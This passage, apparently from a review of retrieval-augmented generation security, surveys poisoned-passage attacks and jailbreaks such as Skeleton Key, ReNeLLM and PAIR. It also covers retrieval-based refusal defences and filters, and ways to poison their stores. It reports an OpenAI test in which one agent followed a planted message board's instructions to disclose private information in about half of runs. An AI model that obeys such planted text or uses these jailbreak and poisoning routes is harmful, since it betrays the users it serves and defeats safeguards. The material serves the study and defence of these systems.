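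One reason is that the models were prompted to reason about whether the passages contained enough information. The passages did, but the information was false. A prompt to consider whether it was true might have worked better, though these models had little knowledge to compare it with, as they answered only 12 per cent of the misleading questions correctly without passages. Methods that compare a model's answers with and without passages catch more false passages, but they also discard many good answers, and they fail when the model's memory contains the same mistake as the passage.

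The benchmark counts any answer to a misleading question as a failure, even a correct one. This makes little difference to the result, because across all five methods only 4.3 per cent of these answers were correct and 59.6 per cent repeated the planted name, date or number.

### Passages inside the reasoning

The position of the passages may matter too. Reasoning models write a working section, which the user may not see, before their final answer. Standard RAG puts the passages in the prompt, before the working section. Tang, Guo and Ni (2025), in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put them inside the working section, on the theory that the model would check them as it checks its own steps.

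They gave four models the top five passages from BM25, without an attack. As a control, they left the passages in the prompt and moved only the instruction for using them into the reasoning. The table shows average F1, which here measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Standard RAG | Instruction in the reasoning | Passages in the reasoning |
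|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

For the two smaller Qwen models, most of the gain came from the instruction, and moving the passages added only one or two points. For Qwen3-32B, only moving the passages helped. The last model gained least. It had learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating another model's output. Tang and colleagues suggest that this taught it less about correcting its own errors, but one distilled model is too few to test this explanation.

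In a separate test, putting deliberately misleading passages inside the reasoning also gave better answers than standard RAG, though the gain was again smaller for the distilled model. In one example, a passage placed Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeated the error under standard RAG but corrected it when the passage was part of the reasoning. The improvement does not seem to come from more reasoning, since outputs became much shorter on two datasets. On one, Qwen3-32B's average output fell from 2,267 to 1,199 characters.

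The false passages in this test were made by replacing a correct name with a random one of the same type. Unlike DenialRAG passages, they did not argue for the change, and they contained no instructions. The method also puts third-party text inside the model's own reasoning, which is the opposite of isolating raw text from the model that writes the answer. If the model treats that text as its own thought, it might be more likely to follow an instruction there than one in a clearly marked passage. This should be tested before the method is used.

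Results from larger reasoning models don't show that reasoning reliably protects them. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ gave the attacker's answer in nearly every case when the retriever supplied instructions not to check. For Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent with safeguards and extended reasoning, and zero with safeguards alone. The difference is too small to show that extended reasoning is harmful, but there is no sign here that it helps. Reasoning helps most when the model has something to check against and a prompt that tells it to check.

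### When one search shapes the next

In a single search, a false passage can only affect the answer. In a repeated search, it can also affect which evidence the system looks for next. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, describe a common way of building the later queries:

query at step i = facts selected in steps 1 to i − 1 + original question

Suppose a user asks where the architect of a concert hall studied, and a planted passage names the wrong architect. The next query then contains the wrong name and retrieves accurate passages about the wrong person's education, so the final answer is false. Filtering those passages would not catch the error, and retrieving more of them would only add support for the wrong answer.

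The same problem limits the guarantees that come from answering separately, because each guarantee covers one question and one set of passages. If an error in the first step changes the second question, a proof that the system answers that question correctly doesn't help the user.

More searches also create more chances to retrieve planted text. If each of five searches had an independent 10 per cent chance of returning planted text, the chance of retrieving it at least once would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. But later searches can also retrieve evidence that exposes an earlier error, and an attacker may find it hard to predict the wording of intermediate queries.

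In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG passages worked about as well in a system that alternates searching with reasoning as in standard RAG, and somewhat better in one that splits the question into parts. The attackers wrote these passages for the original question, so the test doesn't show how well passages aimed at an intermediate question would work. Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that access to more documents doesn't ensure that an agent checks what it has already accepted. The research agents they tested often adopted the conclusion of one misleading document, although they could keep searching.

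ReliableRAG is designed to keep false facts out of the next query. It breaks the documents into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and a language model rates the credibility of every statement in advance. At each step, the system selects statements that are credible and close to the query. It also develops several lines of reasoning in parallel, each with its own query, so a false statement in one may not affect the others. Jiang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on three sets of multi-step questions with planted misinformation.

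Reducing a passage to such statements removes most of its rhetoric, including the explanation that makes a denial persuasive. But the credibility rating still depends on a language model's judgement, and a false claim about a company's internal affairs may look as plausible as a true one. The model that extracts the statements also has to read the raw text, so an instruction in that text could still influence it.

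An agent that browses freely can also come across instructions unrelated to its task. OpenAI tested this with a simulated message board that urged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found the board in nearly every run. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84 per cent of runs and followed its instructions 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary browsing. The difference between the models suggests that training can teach an agent to read such text without obeying it.

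## Retrieval as a protection

A model that acts on the text it retrieves is vulnerable to planted text, but defenders can also use this tendency to protect it. They can supply the model with facts it lacks, or with examples of how to handle a harmful request.

### Supplying facts

The first kind of protection is the ordinary purpose of RAG, which is to help models answer questions correctly. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary questions. The models answered 4 to 10 per cent correctly from memory and 82 to 92 per cent correctly when given a passage containing the answer. They answered only 20 to 33 per cent correctly when the prompt contained distractors and a limited amount of the right evidence.

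Correct passages also give the model evidence that contradicts a planted passage, which is why adding genuine passages or a clean second database made attacks less successful in earlier experiments.

### Supplying examples of refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round this training, for instance by hiding the request in a programming task. Retraining a model for every new jailbreak is slow and expensive. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) retrieve examples of refusals instead of retraining the model.

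Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) starts with a store of 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. For every user prompt, an encoder finds the four most similar requests, and the system puts them and their refusals in front of the prompt as examples of what to refuse. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a set of harmful requests, pairs the results with refusals and adds them to the store.

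A few examples in the prompt can be enough to protect a model if they show the same jailbreak that the attacker is using. With four such examples, average attack success across three models fell below 10 per cent. Examples of a different jailbreak helped much less. In Skeleton Key, the attacker claims to be working in a research setting and asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. This attack succeeded 53.4 per cent of the time without a defence and 42.5 per cent with examples of ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that disguises the request as code or a table to complete.

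SCR depends on retrieving examples of the right type. For the Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM attacks, nearly all of the top four retrieved examples matched the attack once the store held 8 to 16 examples of it, even among 50,000 others. The match rate was lower for an attack that translates the request into Marathi, partly because the store already contained other multilingual prompts.

In the full test, Chen and colleagues added 100 examples of each of these three attacks and tried 100 new prompts per attack. They also tested four older attacks but describe no added examples for them. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The middle column gives results for a defence that puts the same refusals in every prompt.

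| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |
| Meaningless suffix (GCG-T) | 34.9 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Fifty examples of harmful answers (ICA) | 45.4 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| Prompt refined by another model (PAIR) | 33.3 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| Several lines of refinement (TAP) | 29.8 | 17.9 | 10.1 |

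SCR's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Against Skeleton Key, it cut the attack's success rate from 52.0 to 10.2 per cent for Llama but only from 42.9 to 32.6 per cent for Qwen. The new Skeleton Key prompts shared a template with the stored examples, which made retrieval easy. SCR's advantage over fixed examples was smaller against PAIR, which rewrites its prompts each time.

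### What the examples cost

Using fewer examples made little difference. Across Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the average attack success rate was 18.5 per cent with two examples, 17.6 with three and 16.2 with four, compared with 55.9 without a defence. These small differences may be noise, because the rate for Qwen on ReNeLLM with four examples is 21 per cent in this comparison and 15 per cent in the main one.

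On harmless tasks, SCR lowered average scores from 70.3 to 69.1 per cent in school mathematics and left them unchanged at 63.3 per cent in general knowledge. In programming, Llama's score fell by 4.3 points and Qwen's rose by 11.6. With SCR, the knowledge test took 81 seconds instead of 49, and the encoder needed 29 gigabytes of extra memory.

None of these tasks resembles a harmful request, so the scores do not measure how often SCR makes a model refuse wrongly. If a nurse asked which dose of a drug is fatal, SCR would add four refusals of similar questions to the prompt, and the model might copy them. SCR also has no similarity cut-off, so it puts four refusals in front of even a mathematics problem. A cut-off would prevent this, but if it were set too high, SCR would also fail to add refusals to jailbreak prompts with unfamiliar wording.

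### Judging a prompt by similar ones

A store of known attacks can also help a filter decide whether a prompt should reach the model. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) first compares each prompt with its three most similar known jailbreaks. If these don't match closely enough, a second step compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. A third step checks the model's answer against a store of answers that earlier jailbreaks produced.

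With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, the system detected 93.9 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0 per cent for Llama Guard 4, the best ordinary filter in the comparison. The system wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of 1,000 harmless prompts, against 0.1 per cent for Llama Guard 4. It detected every jailbreak from two attacks with fixed templates, but only 70 to 77 per cent of those from PAIR, depending on the protected model. This fits the pattern in SCR's results, since a store recognises repeated wording best.

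An attacker who knows about the store will try to write prompts unlike anything in it, whereas someone planting a passage in a corpus wants the passage to resemble the question. Chang and colleagues simulated the first kind of attacker by replacing words with synonyms until the prompts looked less familiar. More prompts then passed the first comparison, but overall detection improved, perhaps because the changes made the attack strategy easier to recognise.

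Earlier systems used stores differently. *RePD* (2024) retrieves the jailbreak template most similar to the prompt and uses it to teach the model to separate the harmful question from its disguise. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a moderation system from Meta, retrieves equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples similar to the prompt and gives them to its classifier. On unfamiliar prompts for image generators, its average score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.303 without examples to 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight.

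### The number of neighbours and the threshold

Suppose a filter scores each prompt by its average similarity to the k nearest known attacks and refuses if the score reaches a threshold. These similarities are invented:

| Prompt | Three nearest attacks | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with many stored examples | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreak with one stored example | 0.90, 0.62, 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
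| Harmless role-play | 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics question | 0.45, 0.44, 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With k = 1, a threshold of 0.85 stops both jailbreaks and lets both harmless prompts through. With k = 3, the newer jailbreak scores below the role-play, so no threshold can stop that jailbreak without also refusing the role-play. A small k allows a faster response to new attacks, but it also means that one mislabelled entry can determine the outcome.

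For a fixed k, lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured this trade-off for a prompt filter that did not use retrieval. Changing the threshold had a much larger effect on some test sets than on others, because the filter classified some harmful prompts with less confidence than others. The threshold that classified prompts best (0.60) does not necessarily give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of wrongful refusal.

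One threshold may not suit every kind of attack. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stores patterns of indirect prompt injection, each with its own threshold. The system can lower a pattern's threshold after a missed attack, and raise it or record an exception after a false alarm. When the store started empty, the cumulative attack success rate was 35.0 per cent after five attacks and 6.1 per cent after 80, which implies a rate of about 4 per cent for the last 75.

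### When harmless documents weaken refusal

However, ordinary retrieval can make models more likely to answer harmful questions unsafely. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the top five documents from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the questions without documents and 9.2 per cent with them. The rate was still 7.9 per cent when the documents were safe, and adding more documents led to more unsafe answers. An and colleagues suggest that harmless text on a dangerous subject can lead a model to draw on unsafe information from its training.

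Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this explanation on their five newer models by choosing the documents themselves. They asked 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, each under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of responses that correctly supplied the harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
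| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Documents that contained the answer had by far the largest effect. Documents on the same topic lowered the figure for three models and raised it slightly for Phi and Qwen. Harmfulness ratings from three automatic judges rose clearly only for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given documents on the topic, it noted that they lacked the answer but still supplied one.

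Random documents produced the safest responses, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the loss of safety. But in many of these responses, the model refused only on the grounds that the documents lacked the information. Phi, for example, refused one question as dangerous when it had no documents, but with documents about gardening it answered only that they did not cover the subject. A model that refuses on these grounds could answer the question once the retriever finds the information.

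The newer test therefore supports the original finding for only some models. The results may differ partly because the tests define a harmless document differently. An encyclopedia article can be safe to publish and still contain a fact that completes a dangerous answer, and the newer test put such articles in a separate condition. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms. They also ran each condition only once, so neither result necessarily holds for the leading models of late 2026.

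Retrieved text can also make a model's safety filters less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful questions, giving them each question first alone and then with five Wikipedia documents. The documents changed the verdict on 10.9 per cent of questions on average, and 72 per cent of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24 per cent of questions. Adding just one document produced most of the effect.

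With harmless questions, most changes went from wrong to right. The documents thus seem to push filters towards answering "safe", much as a looser threshold would. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five filters it raised the proportion of changes that were harmful. An operator can avoid the problem by showing the input filter only the user's question, though that filter then can't catch instructions hidden in the documents.

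### Who can write to the store

In the protective cases, the defender controls the store and chooses each entry either to answer a question or to demonstrate a refusal. Similarity alone doesn't ensure that a passage is protective, because a passage that contains the answer is useful for an ordinary question but dangerous for a harmful one.

Anyone who can write to the store can use it to mislead the classifier. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in Class-RAG's store and removed the explanations. The classifier then labelled 99.49 per cent of safe prompts unsafe, but only 12.29 per cent of unsafe prompts safe. They attribute this difference to the underlying model's safety training. Such an attack would mainly cause the system to refuse safe prompts. However, the test changed the whole store, and an attacker who controlled only a few entries would affect only prompts close to those entries.

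SCR has a more direct weakness, which its developers did not test. An attacker could store a jailbreak paired with a helpful answer and later send nearly the same jailbreak. Because the attacker writes both the stored jailbreak and the later one, four such entries could fill all four places in the prompt, whatever the other 50,000 entries contain. The ICA attack in the table above shows that examples of harmful answers can make models comply, but it uses fifty examples, and four might have less effect.

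Automatic updates could let an attacker influence a filter's stored examples without direct access to them. GuardrailAgent collects jailbreaks from public datasets that it selects partly by popularity, so someone could publish a dataset that labels harmless prompts as attacks. It also stores prompts whose answers its last step flags, so a false alarm could cause refusals later. The filter in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compares a prompt with stored attacks and stored harmless prompts, gives it the label of the closer group and saves the final verdict. If the filter misses an attack, the saved example could make the next similar attack look harmless.

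AgentAntibody places more checks on its updates. It adds a new pattern only after the user confirms that an attack succeeded, removes names and web addresses from the pattern, and replays the event to see whether the change works. If the change fails, the store stays as it was. These checks make poisoning harder, but the first attack of a new kind has to succeed, and the user has to notice it, before AgentAntibody can add a pattern for it.
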